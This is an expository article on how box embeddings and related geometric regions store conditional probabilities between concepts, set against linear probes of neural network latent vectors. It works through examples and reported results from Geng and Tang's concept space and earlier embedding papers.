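# Pairwise entailment queries in a learned concept space, compared with probing latent vectors

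## What it means to ask a learned system how two concepts relate

An entailment query measures how a trained machine-learning system relates two concepts. It returns the probability that something falls under the first concept, given that it falls under the second. The probability of "animal" given "dog" should be 1, because every dog is an animal, while that of "brown" given "dog" should be somewhere between 0 and 1. These probabilities would help people inspect a system before relying on it. In *A Concept-Centric Approach to Multi-Modality Learning*, Geng and Tang (2024) suggest using them to check whether a system associates "monarch" more closely with "male" than with "female", and to correct the system if it does.

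Some systems give every concept its own region in a learned space and compute the probability that one concept entails another directly from the overlap of their regions. Most neural networks contain no such regions, so a researcher who wants to find out how a network relates "dog" to "animal" has to work from the numbers it computes for particular photographs or sentences.

### Concepts, latent vectors and probes

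A concept is a named property or category, such as "brown", "dog" or "animal", that an input either has or lacks. The name matters because a person has to be able to read the result. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that route their predictions through concepts, describes those concepts as "ideally human-understandable". Treating concepts as yes-or-no is a simplification, since a spaniel can be half brown, but it makes it possible to count the inputs that have a concept.

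A system with a fixed vocabulary of concepts can answer questions only about those concepts. One of Geng and Tang's datasets, CLEVR, consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and its vocabulary has 15 entries, all of them colours, shapes, materials or sizes. The vocabulary includes "brown" but not "dog" or "animal", so a concept space built from CLEVR cannot answer a question about either.

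Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before. That list is the input's latent vector at that layer, and the latent space is the space of all such lists. The larger of the two image networks in Geng and Tang's experiments condenses a photograph of a brown dog to a latent vector of 768 numbers. Usually, no single number in the vector means "dog". Researchers who tried to read networks one unit at a time found that single units respond to several kinds of feature (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

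An embedding is a vector, or some other geometric object, that stands for a word, a text or an image in a space where position carries meaning. The common way to compare two embeddings is a similarity score. The simplest, as described by Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the vectors. Both scores are the same whichever vector comes first, so a single cosine for "dog" and "animal" cannot show that all dogs are animals while most animals are not dogs. Opitz and colleagues also point out that it is often unclear whether a high score reflects similar meaning, a looser relatedness, relevance to a search, or just shared words.

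A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's latent vectors. If the classifier is linear, it multiplies each entry of the latent vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights form a vector, so a linear probe for "dog" picks out a direction in latent space along which photographs of dogs tend to score high. Training this probe requires photographs labelled as showing a dog or not.

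### Conditional probability as graded entailment

In logic, one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "This is a dog" entails "this is an animal". The relation is all or nothing, and it has no room for the fact that dogs are often brown and almost never purple. Conditional probability supplies the degrees:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The entailment probability of A given B is 1 if A applies whenever B does, and 0 if the two never apply together.

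In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, each of a single object, 400 show an animal, 50 of those animals are dogs, 100 photographs show something brown, and 20 show a brown dog. Then P(animal|dog) is 50/50, or 1, and P(dog|animal) is 50/400, or 0.125. The two answers differ because the same 50 photographs are divided by the number of dogs in the first case and the number of animals in the second. Similarly, P(brown|dog) is 20/50, or 0.4, and P(dog|brown) is 20/100, or 0.2.

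An entailment probability also has to be compared with a baseline, which is how often the entailed concept occurs overall. One photograph in ten in this collection shows something brown, so a value of 0.4 means that knowing the object is a dog makes brown four times as likely. If 40 per cent of the photographs showed something brown, the same 0.4 would mean that knowing the object is a dog does not change the probability of brown.

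### From sets of images to probabilities

The graded notion comes from research on image captions. Some theories of meaning define the denotation of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, Young, Lai and colleagues (2014) replaced the possible worlds with photographs, so the visual denotation of a phrase is the set of images it truthfully describes. Entailment then becomes a relation between sets. For example, every image of a poodle running on a beach is also an image of a dog running, so the first set lies inside the second.

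To estimate these sets, Young and colleagues collected 31,783 photographs of everyday scenes, each with captions from five people. A program then shortened the captions by rule. It dropped modifiers ("red shirt" became "shirt"), extracted simpler phrases and replaced nouns with their hypernyms, which are more general terms, so that "poodle" became "dog". Each shortened phrase kept its link to the photograph it came from. The result was a hierarchy of about 1.75 million phrases, of which 230,811 described more than one image. Writing D(s) for the set of images linked to phrase s, they defined the probability of one phrase given another as

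P(s|t) = |D(s) ∩ D(t)| / |D(t)|

where the bars mean "the number of images in".

They derived a second score from the same counts, normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two phrases share an image than chance would predict. This score is the same whichever phrase comes first. In the invented collection above, it is about 0.35 for "dog" and "brown" and 0.31 for "dog" and "animal", so it ranks "brown" closer to "dog". The conditional probabilities, 0.4 and 1, reverse that order. Conditional probability, which has a direction, is the better score for questions of entailment.

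A table of counts covers only phrases that occur in the captions. Lai and Hockenmaier (2017), in *Learning to Predict Denotational Probabilities For Modeling Entailment*, kept the conditional score but trained a neural network to predict it for new phrases. The network assigns each phrase a region whose size represents the phrase's probability, and the overlap of two regions represents their joint probability. On 4.6 million pairs in which at least one phrase was new, the predictions had a correlation of 0.949 with the values computed from counts. The correlation fell to 0.696 on the small subset of pairs that contained a word absent from the training data.

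Geng and Tang apply the same ratio to labels. They divide the number of objects with both labels by the number with the second label, and fit their regions to the resulting values.

### Meaning, co-occurrence and causation

Lai and Hockenmaier intend the conditional score to capture relations that hold "due to commonsense knowledge, hyponymy, etc." (hyponymy is the relation of "dog" to "animal"). That breadth helps predict what a picture shows, but it also means you cannot tell from the score alone why two concepts go together. A high score can have at least three different causes.

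Two concepts can be related by meaning, co-occurrence or causation. P(animal|dog) is 1 because of what the words mean, and it stays at 1 in any collection with complete labels. Co-occurrence depends on the collection. P(brown|dog) is 0.4 in the invented example, but it would be nearly 0 if the dogs photographed were Dalmatians. Causation concerns what would happen if someone intervened. Fire causes smoke, yet in a collection full of clean gas flames P(fire|smoke) can easily exceed P(smoke|fire), so we can't infer the direction of causation from which probability is larger. Two concepts can also have a high entailment probability because they share a cause, as wet streets and open umbrellas do when it rains.

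In the caption data, the conditional probability sometimes ranks these relations in the wrong order. Young and colleagues report a probability of 0.962 for "sit" given "eat lunch", although sitting is only a habit, since people can eat lunch standing up. They report only 0.32 for "ascend" given "walk up stair", which they describe as an entailment. Walking up a stair always means ascending, but few captions of such a scene are likely to express both ideas in words that the rules can match, and a photograph counts only if at least one caption does. Young and colleagues acknowledge that the sets are probably incomplete for this kind of reason. For example, "soccer player" has 251 images and "soccer game" only 119.

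Better prediction does not remove the ambiguity. Lai and Hockenmaier also trained their network on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people have marked as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The training target was 0.9 for an entailed pair, 0.5 for a neutral one and 0.001 for a contradiction. The median predictions on test pairs were in the right order, at 0.72, 0.46 and 0.19, but an entailed pair and a neutral pair could still get the same score. The network predicted 0.86 for two women being at a bar, given two women having drinks and smoking at the bar, which is an entailment. It also predicted 0.86 for "People are playing music", given a group of young people on stage with instruments, a pair marked neutral. Both values are sensible as probabilities, but no cut-off on the score could separate the sentence that is entailed from the one that is merely likely.

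Even a textbook entailment depends on how people label. If annotators give each photograph only its most specific category, they will label a dog "dog" but not "animal", and P(animal|dog) estimated from the label counts will be 0. This matters in practice for Geng and Tang's method because their training objective for images assumes one category per object, so no two category words can apply to the same object, whatever the words mean. They present their framework as covering only entailment so far and leave more diverse relations to future work.

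### Two ways to get an answer

Suppose someone wants to know how a system relates "dog" and "animal".

Most of the work on a concept space is done before anyone queries it. The builder fixes a vocabulary, counts how often each pair of labels occurs together, and adjusts one region per concept until the overlaps match the counts. In Geng and Tang's version, the regions are boxes in a 50-dimensional space, each described by 100 numbers. A program can then answer the query without any photographs. It looks up the boxes for "dog" and "animal" and divides the size of their overlap by the size of the "dog" box. If the "dog" box lies wholly inside the "animal" box, the answer is 1. Dividing by the size of the "animal" box instead gives the probability that an animal is a dog.

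To probe latent vectors, a researcher gathers labelled photographs, runs them through an ordinary network and records the latent vectors at some layer. The researcher then trains a linear probe on these vectors to detect "dog", and another in the same way to detect "animal". Each probe can estimate from a new photograph's latent vector whether its concept applies, but neither contains the probability of one concept given the other. Getting that probability takes a further step, such as running both probes over a large set of photographs and counting how often the "animal" probe fires when the "dog" probe does.

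Geng and Tang argue that a concept space is easy to query, "contrary to latent spaces or learned ML model parameters", and that the same questions about pairs of concepts would be "computationally expensive if not infeasible in traditional latent spaces". (They call their queries "probing", although they do not use a probe in the usual sense.) Their reasoning is clearest on their project page, where they contrast a persistent store of knowledge that can be queried directly with models that hold knowledge implicitly in their parameters and activate it only in response to inputs. The contrast is fair as a description, but their 2024 paper reports no measurement of the time or number of operations needed to get a comparable answer from latent vectors.

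The phrase also combines two claims that need different evidence. A computation that takes a lot of resources can still be well worth running once, while an infeasible one gives no answer however many resources are available. A fair comparison also has to include the labelling and fitting needed to build the concept space.

Whether entailment queries are the better instrument therefore depends on three questions.

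The number a query returns can be wrong because it doesn't match the counts behind it, or because those counts don't accurately reflect how the concepts relate, as in the stair example.

A single query requires a different amount of computation from the whole system, and both amounts change with the number of concepts and pairs.

If the regions in a concept space are fitted to label counts, the answer to an entailment query describes how the concepts relate in the labels. A network that later uses those regions may or may not rely on these relations. Probes seem to come closer to showing what the network has learned because they start from its own latent vectors, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on vectors that have no causal connection to the network's output.

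## How boxes store conditional probabilities between concepts

A box embedding models each concept as an axis-aligned box whose volume represents the concept's probability. Researchers developed this design from a simpler one that records only whether one concept falls under another.

### Order embeddings

The simpler design, from *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues, 2015), gives each concept a single vector of non-negative numbers. One concept falls under another if its vector is at least as large as the other's in every entry. The zero vector therefore stands for the most general concept, and concepts become more specific as the entries grow.

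In two dimensions, "animal" could have the vector (1, 0.5) and "dog" the vector (2, 1.5). Both entries for "dog" are larger, which represents that dogs are a kind of animal. Each vector is the corner of a region, called a cone, that extends without limit towards larger values. The cone for "dog" lies inside the cone for "animal". If training also places the cone for "poodle" inside the one for "dog", it must lie inside the one for "animal" too, so the relation between "poodle" and "animal" needs no separate training.

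To train the vectors, Vendrov and colleagues penalise violations of the order. For the claim that x falls under y, the penalty is

E(x, y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)²

In the example, the claim that a dog is an animal has a penalty of 0, and the claim that an animal is a dog has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Training lowers the penalty for true pairs and raises it above a fixed margin for false ones.

"Order-Embeddings of Images and Language" tests the method on WordNet, an English database that links each noun to more general terms, called hypernyms. Following the links upwards gives 838,073 pairs of a term and a more general term. The test used 4,000 withheld pairs, along with false pairs made by swapping in a random concept. Order embeddings classified 90.6 per cent correctly as true or false, compared with 84.2 per cent for the same model with cosine similarity, which ignores the order of the terms.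 However, chaining together the links in the training data, without any learning, reached 88.2 per cent.

The direction mattered far more in a test that matched photographs with captions. When Vendrov and colleagues treated a caption as more general than the photograph it describes, a correct caption ranked first for 46.7 per cent of photographs. The figure fell to 11.2 per cent when they reversed the order.

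An order embedding gives a yes-or-no answer to whether one concept entails another, with a penalty that measures how badly the pair violates the order. It cannot store the fact that 40 per cent of dogs are brown.

### Why cones cannot express "less likely"

Lai and Hockenmaier kept these vectors and gave each cone a size. A cone is infinitely large by ordinary measures, so they weighted the space with a density that falls off exponentially away from the origin and adds up to 1. The probability of a concept with vector x is then

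P(x) = exp(−Σ xᵢ)

The overlap of two cones is another cone, whose corner takes the larger of the two entries in each position. The conditional probability follows:

P(x|y) = exp(Σ yᵢ − Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ))

For the vectors above, P(animal) is about 0.22 and P(dog) about 0.03. P(animal|dog) is 1 and P(dog|animal) is about 0.14, so the vectors now yield graded values in both directions.

The formula goes wrong for concepts that exclude each other. Suppose "plant" has the vector (0.5, 2). Neither "plant" nor "animal" falls under the other, which is correct. But their cones overlap far from the origin, so the formula gives P(animal|plant) = exp(2.5 − 3), or about 0.61. This is nearly three times the probability of "animal" without knowing that something is a plant.

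Better training cannot fix this. The larger of two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, so P(x, y) is never less than P(x)P(y). Dividing by P(y) shows that P(x|y) is never less than P(x), which means that learning that one concept applies can never make another less likely. Lai and Hockenmaier point this out and note that their model can at best treat two mutually exclusive phrases as independent.

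Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, proved that the limit holds for any cone model in which the probability of a cone is a product of one factor per dimension. Then every cone corresponds to a box inside a cube with sides of length 1, and all the boxes share the same upper corner. Along any one dimension, two concepts become intervals of lengths a and b that both end at 1. The shorter interval lies inside the longer, so they share a length of min(a, b), which is at least a × b because neither length exceeds 1. Multiplying over the dimensions gives a joint probability at least as large as the product of the separate probabilities.

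This limit does more harm when the concepts are common. Most phrases in captions describe a small share of the photographs, so a conditional probability that cannot fall below that share can still be close to 0. Lai and Hockenmaier's training data included about 2 million pairs with a target of exactly 0, and the predictions still matched the counts well. But if half the objects in a collection are metal and the other half rubber, a cone model that gives "metal" its correct probability cannot return less than 0.5 for P(metal|rubber), which should be 0.

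### Boxes with two free corners

Vilnis and colleagues removed the shared corner. They gave each concept two vectors, one for the minimum of its box along each dimension and one for the maximum. The boxes lie in a cube of volume 1, so the volume of a box can serve directly as a probability:

P(A) = Π (Aᵢ,max − Aᵢ,min)

where Π means multiplying over all the dimensions. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, if there is any overlap at all. Along each dimension it starts at the larger of the two minimums and ends at the smaller of the two maximums. If the start comes after the end in even one dimension, the boxes are disjoint and the joint probability is 0. The entailment probability is

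P(A|B) = Vol(A ∩ B) / Vol(B)

Three boxes in two dimensions are enough for a worked example.

| Concept | First dimension | Second dimension | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.16 |
| animal | 0 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.64 |
| brown | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.16 |

The overlap of "dog" and "animal" runs from 0.1 to 0.5 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. That is the whole "dog" box, so P(animal|dog) = 0.16/0.16 = 1, while P(dog|animal) = 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. The overlap of "dog" and "brown" runs from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. Its volume is 0.08, so P(brown|dog) = 0.08/0.16 = 0.5. Since P(brown) is 0.16, something is about three times as likely to be brown if it is known to be a dog.

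These boxes also determine probabilities that nobody considered when placing them. The "brown" box lies inside the "animal" box, so P(animal|brown) is 1, meaning that every brown thing in this space is an animal. Stretching "brown" to run from 0.3 to 1 in the first dimension lowers P(animal|brown) to about 0.71 and leaves P(brown|dog) at 0.5, but it also raises P(brown) from 0.16 to 0.28 and lowers P(dog|brown) from 0.5 to about 0.29. Since every box takes part in many pairs, correcting one probability usually changes others.

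A "plant" box from 0.85 to 1 in the first dimension would not touch "dog" or "animal", so P(animal|plant) would correctly be 0. Vilnis and colleagues proved that two boxes can represent any correlation between a pair of concepts. Identical boxes have a correlation of 1, and disjoint boxes that together fill the cube have a correlation of −1. The proof concerns one pair at a time, and many boxes cannot always be placed so that every pair has the right correlation.

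A query can involve more than two concepts, because the overlap of three or more boxes is still a box. Vilnis and colleagues fitted two-dimensional boxes to 19 invented concepts, using only the probabilities of single concepts and pairs. The probability of "plant" was 0.20 overall, 0.37 given "green" and 0 given "snake". It was 0.78 given "cactus" and 0.85 given both "American" and "cactus", though both should be 1 because all cacti are plants. The probabilities changed in sensible directions, but the fit was only approximate even for this small set.

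Because both directions of a query divide the same overlap,

P(A|B) / P(B|A) = P(A) / P(B)

Of the two conditional probabilities for a pair of concepts, the larger is always the probability of the more common concept given the rarer one, whether the probabilities come from boxes or from counts. If P(animal|dog) exceeds P(dog|animal), that shows only that animals are more common than dogs. The evidence that dogs are animals is a P(animal|dog) close to 1.

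### Why disjoint boxes stop learning

Gradient descent is the usual way to find box corners that fit a list of target probabilities. A program starts with rough boxes, computes how the error would change if each corner moved slightly, moves the corners in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

This fails when two boxes should overlap but do not. Suppose "brown" starts out running from 0.6 to 1 in the first dimension, and "dog" ends at 0.5. The target for P(brown|dog) is 0.5, but the computed value is 0. If the program moves the left edge of "brown" from 0.6 to 0.59, the overlap is still 0. No small movement changes the overlap, so the error doesn't show which way to move the boxes.

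Vilnis and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the overlap of disjoint boxes with a stand-in:

P(A) + P(B) − Vol(smallest box that encloses both)

In the example, adding the volumes of the two boxes and subtracting the volume of the box enclosing them gives 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.04. A negative value is not a valid probability, but it rises as the boxes move closer and the enclosing box shrinks. Once the boxes touch, the program uses their true overlap instead.

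Li, Vilnis and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothing the Geometry of Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, replaced the stand-in with boxes that have blurred edges. Let s be the smaller maximum minus the larger minimum along one dimension. The exact length of the overlap is s if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Blurring the edges with a bell curve turns this into a smooth function, which Li and colleagues approximated with the softplus function:

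length = t × log(1 + exp(s/t))

Here log is the natural logarithm and t sets the amount of blurring. With t = 0.1, the gap of 0.1 between "dog" and "brown" (s = −0.1) gives a length of about 0.031, which grows as the gap closes. A true overlap of 0.4 gives 0.402, so smoothing hardly changes the length when boxes already overlap well. However, disjoint boxes never get a probability of exactly 0. Li and colleagues found the largest improvements on sparse data, where many conditional probabilities should be low and the boxes nearly disjoint.

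High dimensions add a numerical difficulty. Opitz and colleagues point out that a box's volume, as a product of many numbers below 1, shrinks towards 0 as dimensions are added. In 50 dimensions, a box with sides of 0.9 has a volume of about 0.005, and the box for a concept that applies half the time needs sides of about 0.986. Vilnis and colleagues therefore set a minimum length for each side.

### Gumbel boxes

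Disjoint boxes are one case of a wider problem, which *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes as a lack of local identifiability. Parameters are locally identifiable if every small change to them changes how well the model fits. Boxes often violate this condition. For example, if one box lies wholly inside another, sliding the inner box slightly doesn't change the size of their overlap.

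P(animal|dog) is 1 wherever the "dog" box sits inside "animal". This is harmless because "dog" should stay there. But if "plant" also starts inside "animal", P(animal|plant) is 1 at every position inside, so training gives no direction for moving it out. Two boxes that cross like the bars of a plus sign have the same problem. Softplus smoothing does not help in either case, because the boxes already overlap. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained two crossed boxes to reduce their overlap, the version with softplus smoothing made both boxes thinner instead of moving them apart.

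This happens because a program sets the start of the overlap to the larger of the two boxes' minimums and ignores the smaller one. In the worked example, "dog" starts at 0.1 and "brown" at 0.3, so the overlap starts at 0.3 and a small change to the left edge of "dog" doesn't affect it.

Dasgupta and colleagues treat every edge as a random quantity and fit the expected size of the overlap. They chose the Gumbel distribution for the edges because the larger of two Gumbel variables with the same spread β also follows a Gumbel distribution. The overlap of two such boxes is therefore a box of the same kind. If two boxes have left edges centred on a and b, the left edge of the overlap is centred on

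β × log(exp(a/β) + exp(b/β))

With β = 0.1, the left edge of the overlap between "dog" and "brown" moves from 0.3 to about 0.313 and now depends on the left edges of both boxes. A small shift in the left edge of "dog" moves the overlap's edge by about 12 per cent as much, which is enough for gradient descent to use.

The expected length of a side has an exact formula, but it is numerically unstable. Dasgupta and colleagues replace it with

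length ≈ β × log(1 + exp(s/β − 2γ))

where γ is about 0.577 and s is the distance between the centres of the two edges. The approximation is a softplus function again, shifted slightly. To answer a query, they multiply these lengths for the overlap and for the "given" box, and divide the first product by the second.

Switching from softplus boxes to Gumbel boxes helped most where the boxes had little room to move. In one dimension every box is an interval, so two boxes can change places only by passing through each other. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted the 1,182 mammal concepts in WordNet to one dimension and ranked candidate parents and children by conditional probability. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first, rose from 0.851 with softplus boxes to 0.934 with Gumbel boxes. On an artificial tree of 40 concepts, it rose from 0.691 to 0.971.

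### Tests on captions and WordNet

Vilnis and colleagues tested their original boxes on Lai and Hockenmaier's caption data, using the same training and test pairs. A neural network read each phrase and produced the two corners of its box. Over the full test set, the correlation between predicted and counted conditional probabilities was 0.967 with boxes, compared with 0.949 with cones.

For pairs containing a word absent from training, boxes scored 0.900, while cones scored 0.854 when Vilnis and colleagues ran Lai and Hockenmaier's code for comparison. Lai and Hockenmaier had published a score of 0.696 for cones, but on a slightly different version of that subset, so most of the apparent gain over the published score did not come from the boxes. The gains were greatest for small probabilities, which fits the mathematics, since cones cannot lower a probability below its baseline.

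The WordNet results were closer. On the test Vendrov and colleagues designed, 50-dimensional boxes classified 92.2 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 91.7 per cent for cones with the same number of parameters. Adding conditional probabilities derived from the hierarchy raised the boxes' accuracy to 92.3 per cent, matching a method that represents concepts as bell-shaped densities.

WordNet contains no frequencies, so Vilnis and colleagues set the probability of a term to the share of all terms that lie below it in its hierarchy. In the resulting space, P(dog|animal) depends on how many kinds of dog WordNet lists, not on how many animals are dogs.

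Later work made the WordNet test harder. *Representing Joint Hierarchies with Box Embeddings* (Patel, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how earlier box models trained on a large part of the full set of pairs. A program can infer many of the test pairs from those by chaining them together. Dasgupta and colleagues trained only on direct links, such as the one from "dog" to the term immediately above it, and tested on the more distant relations that these links imply. They also used ten false pairs for every true one. Other researchers have run nearly the same test on regions of different shapes.

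### Entailment cones in curved space

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, returned to cones but placed them in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance from a point. The number of terms in a hierarchy can also grow exponentially with depth, so there is room for all of them far from that point.

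They represent each concept as a point x inside a ball of radius 1. A cone starts at the point and opens outwards, away from the centre, and more specific concepts should lie inside it. The angle between the axis of the cone and its side is

ψ(x) = arcsin(K(1 − ‖x‖²)/‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the distance of the point from the centre and K is a constant. With K = 0.1, a concept at distance 0.2 has a cone with an angle of about 29 degrees, and one at distance 0.9 has a cone of about 1 degree. General concepts therefore sit near the centre and have wide cones. Ganea and colleagues derived this formula from the requirement that cones nest. If a point lies in a cone, its own cone has to lie there too.

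The concept v falls under u if the angle at u between the cone's axis and the direction of v is no larger than the cone's angle. In that case the penalty is 0. Otherwise, the penalty is the difference between the two angles.

This score depends on the order of the two concepts, but it is not a probability. For "brown" and "dog", it would be the angle by which the point for "dog" lies outside the cone for "brown", and no rule converts that angle into the share of dogs that are brown. In *Probabilistic Box Embeddings for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Chen, Boratko and colleagues (2021) chose boxes because they needed to predict a confidence value for facts such as the Beatles being a rock band, and neither order embeddings nor hyperbolic cones give scores with a probabilistic meaning.

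### Linear subspaces

*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept as a linear subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. General concepts have subspaces with more dimensions, and a specific concept's subspace should lie inside those of the concepts above it.

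Each subspace has a projection matrix P, which maps any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. The trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of dimensions. Moreira and colleagues score how far concept B falls under concept A as

score(A|B) = Tr(P_A P_B) / Tr(P_B)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when B lies inside A. In three dimensions, if "dog" is the line along the first axis and "animal" is the plane of the first two axes, the score of "animal" given "dog" is 1/1 = 1 and the score of "dog" given "animal" is 1/2.

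The score, which Moreira and colleagues call "Bayes-like", behaves like an ordinary conditional probability only if the same set of perpendicular axes can describe both subspaces. For example, if "brown" is a line halfway between the first axis and the third, the trace of the product is the squared cosine of 45 degrees, so the score of "brown" given "dog" is 0.5. But Moreira and colleagues represent "brown and dog" by the intersection of the two subspaces. The two lines meet only at the origin, so their intersection has no dimensions, and a true conditional probability would be 0.

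Gradient descent cannot gradually adjust a whole number of dimensions, so Moreira and colleagues give each direction a weight between 0 and 1. This makes the score of a concept given itself fall below 1, the value a true conditional probability would have. Training on WordNet links only pushes true pairs above one threshold and false pairs below another, so a score of 0.4 need not correspond to a frequency of 40 per cent.

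The scores still rank pairs roughly as people do. People rated 2,163 pairs of nouns from 0 to 10 for how far one is a type of the other. The rank correlation between these ratings and the subspace scores was 0.683, compared with 0.512 for an earlier method based on points in hyperbolic space.

### How the regions compare

The harder WordNet test gives a rough comparison of the different regions. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that are found. A perfect score is 100. The columns show how many of the implied relations the researchers added to the direct links during training.

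| Region | Source | None | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embeddings | Ganea and colleagues | 43.0 | 69.7 | 84.1 |
| Hyperbolic cones | Ganea and colleagues | 32.2 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Softplus boxes | Dasgupta and colleagues | 45.4 | – | – |
| Gumbel boxes | Dasgupta and colleagues | 51.2 | – | – |
| Gumbel boxes, with a penalty on large boxes | Dasgupta and colleagues | 62.6 | – | – |
| Subspaces, 128 dimensions | Moreira and colleagues | 53.4 | 94.3 | 95.5 |

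Hyperbolic cones do badly when trained on direct links alone and very well once training includes some implied relations. Moreira and colleagues report that subspaces lead when training uses only direct links, but their comparison left out boxes. The best Gumbel boxes had scored 62.6 on nearly the same test six years earlier. The order embeddings and cones in the table are also much smaller models, with 10 numbers per concept, while a subspace in 128 dimensions can need thousands.

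An F1 score measures only how well a method separates true relations from false ones at a chosen cut-off, so a method that returned 0.6 for every true relation and 0.5 for every false one could score 100 even if its probabilities were inaccurate. Researchers can test the probabilities themselves on the caption data and on a set of film ratings. Dasgupta and colleagues used the ratings to predict how likely a viewer is to like one film given that the viewer liked another. The correlation with the true values was 0.878 for the original boxes, 0.899 for softplus boxes and 0.902 for Gumbel boxes. The cone model of Lai and Hockenmaier reached 0.855, about the same as a standard method without regions. On these data, allowing negative correlation and smoothing the edges both improved the predictions, while making the edges random had almost no effect.

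Moreira and colleagues compared subspaces with boxes on sentences. They trained both to decide whether one sentence in the SNLI collection entails another, using the same language model to encode the sentences. Boxes were correct for 91.7 per cent of pairs and subspaces for 91.9 per cent. The gap widened when they combined two statements with "and", without training either method further. The chance that an entailed combination scored above a contradicted one was 90 to 92 per cent for boxes and about 96 per cent for subspaces.

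For combinations with "and not", they report 94 to 96 per cent for subspaces and no figure for boxes, because the space outside a box is not a box. The probability can still be computed from boxes, since the share of dogs that are not brown is 1 minus the share that are. Vilnis and colleagues had already computed more complicated queries of this kind by adding and subtracting the volumes of overlaps.

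## Querying a learned concept space: the procedure and its results

Geng and Tang use box embeddings to store how often the labels on objects occur together. They first fit the concept space to counts of labels, without images. They then train projection models, which are networks that map an image or a sentence to a box in that space. An entailment query needs only the concept space.

### From object labels to target probabilities

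The labels come from three image collections. CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes in which every object has one of eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes. For COCO, people outlined and named individual objects in photographs of everyday scenes. GQA provides a scene graph for each of its photographs that lists the objects, their attributes and their relations. An object in GQA can therefore be labelled both "bus" and "orange".

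Geng and Tang count objects, whereas Young and colleagues counted photographs. For a picture of an orange bus parked in the snow, counting by photograph would record "orange" and "snow" as occurring together, while counting by object records "orange" with "bus" and "white" with "snow".

The target for each ordered pair of concepts is the conditional probability calculated from these labels. In GQA, the target for "orange" given "bus" is 0.043. As with the captions, a property that isn't labeled counts as absent. The target for "old" given "building" is only 0.048, probably more because annotators rarely mention a building's age than because few buildings are old.

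### Fitting the boxes

Training adjusts the corners of the 50-dimensional boxes until the probabilities computed from them come close to the targets. Geng and Tang measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a concept that either applies or doesn't, with a target p and a box value q, it is

KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

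The divergence is 0 if the two values agree, and an error of a given size increases it more near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. Returning 0.032 instead of 0.048 gives a divergence of 0.0036, while returning 0.484 instead of 0.5 gives about 0.0005, although both answers are too low by 0.016. The greater weight on errors near 0 and 1 during training is useful in a large vocabulary, where most concepts rarely go together.

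Many pairs of concepts never share an object. If the training set contained only pairs that occur together, training would not keep the boxes for "bus" and "snow" apart. Negative sampling adds a selection of pairs that do not occur together, so that training also pushes boxes away from each other. Geng and Tang train the space for two epochs (two passes through the training data).

The projection models come afterwards. A projection model turns a photograph of an object into a box, and the overlap of this box with the box for "white" gives the probability that the object is white. Geng and Tang explain on their project page that adding a new type of input means training only a new projection model, while the existing knowledge stays fixed. As long as the concept boxes don't move, a new projection model can't change the answer to any entailment query. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version,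 they report that the projection models converge faster than the baseline models and reach competitive results on two tasks.

### What a query computes

A query takes two concept names, such as "white" and "snow", and returns the share of the second concept's box that the first one's box covers. This share is the product of 50 ratios, one for each dimension, and each ratio is the share of the "snow" box's side that the "white" box covers. With so many ratios multiplied together, the result is sensitive to small errors. Geng and Tang's boxes give 0.910 for this pair, which means that "white" covers 99.81 per cent of each side of "snow" on average (geometric mean). To match the counted value of 0.974, it would have to cover 99.95 per cent.

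The same applies to small probabilities. The boxes give a probability of 0.032 for "old" given "building", which corresponds to an average coverage of 93.3 per cent per side. The counted value of 0.048 requires 94.1 per cent. A shortfall of less than 1 per cent of a side in every dimension is therefore enough to make the answer a third too low.

### Six queries on GQA

Geng and Tang compare the learned and counted values for six pairs of GQA concepts. These three show the range of the results:

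| Query | Counted | Learned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| white given snow | 0.974 | 0.910 | −0.064 |
| old given building | 0.048 | 0.032 | −0.016 |
| orange given bus | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

The mean absolute error over all six pairs is about 0.02, and "white" given "snow" accounts for roughly half of the total error. The value from the boxes, 0.910, is as good as the 0.974 from the counts for showing that snow is usually white. But it is much less accurate for exceptions, since it implies that 9 per cent of snow lacks the label "white", more than three times the 2.6 per cent in the counts.

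An average error of 0.02 also doesn't show that the boxes are accurate for probabilities as small as 0.04. According to the counts, a building is slightly more likely to be labelled "old" than a bus is to be labelled "orange". The boxes reverse that order because their value for "old" is a third too low. In bias checks like the one Geng and Tang propose for "monarch", an error of this size could create or hide a difference if both probabilities are small.

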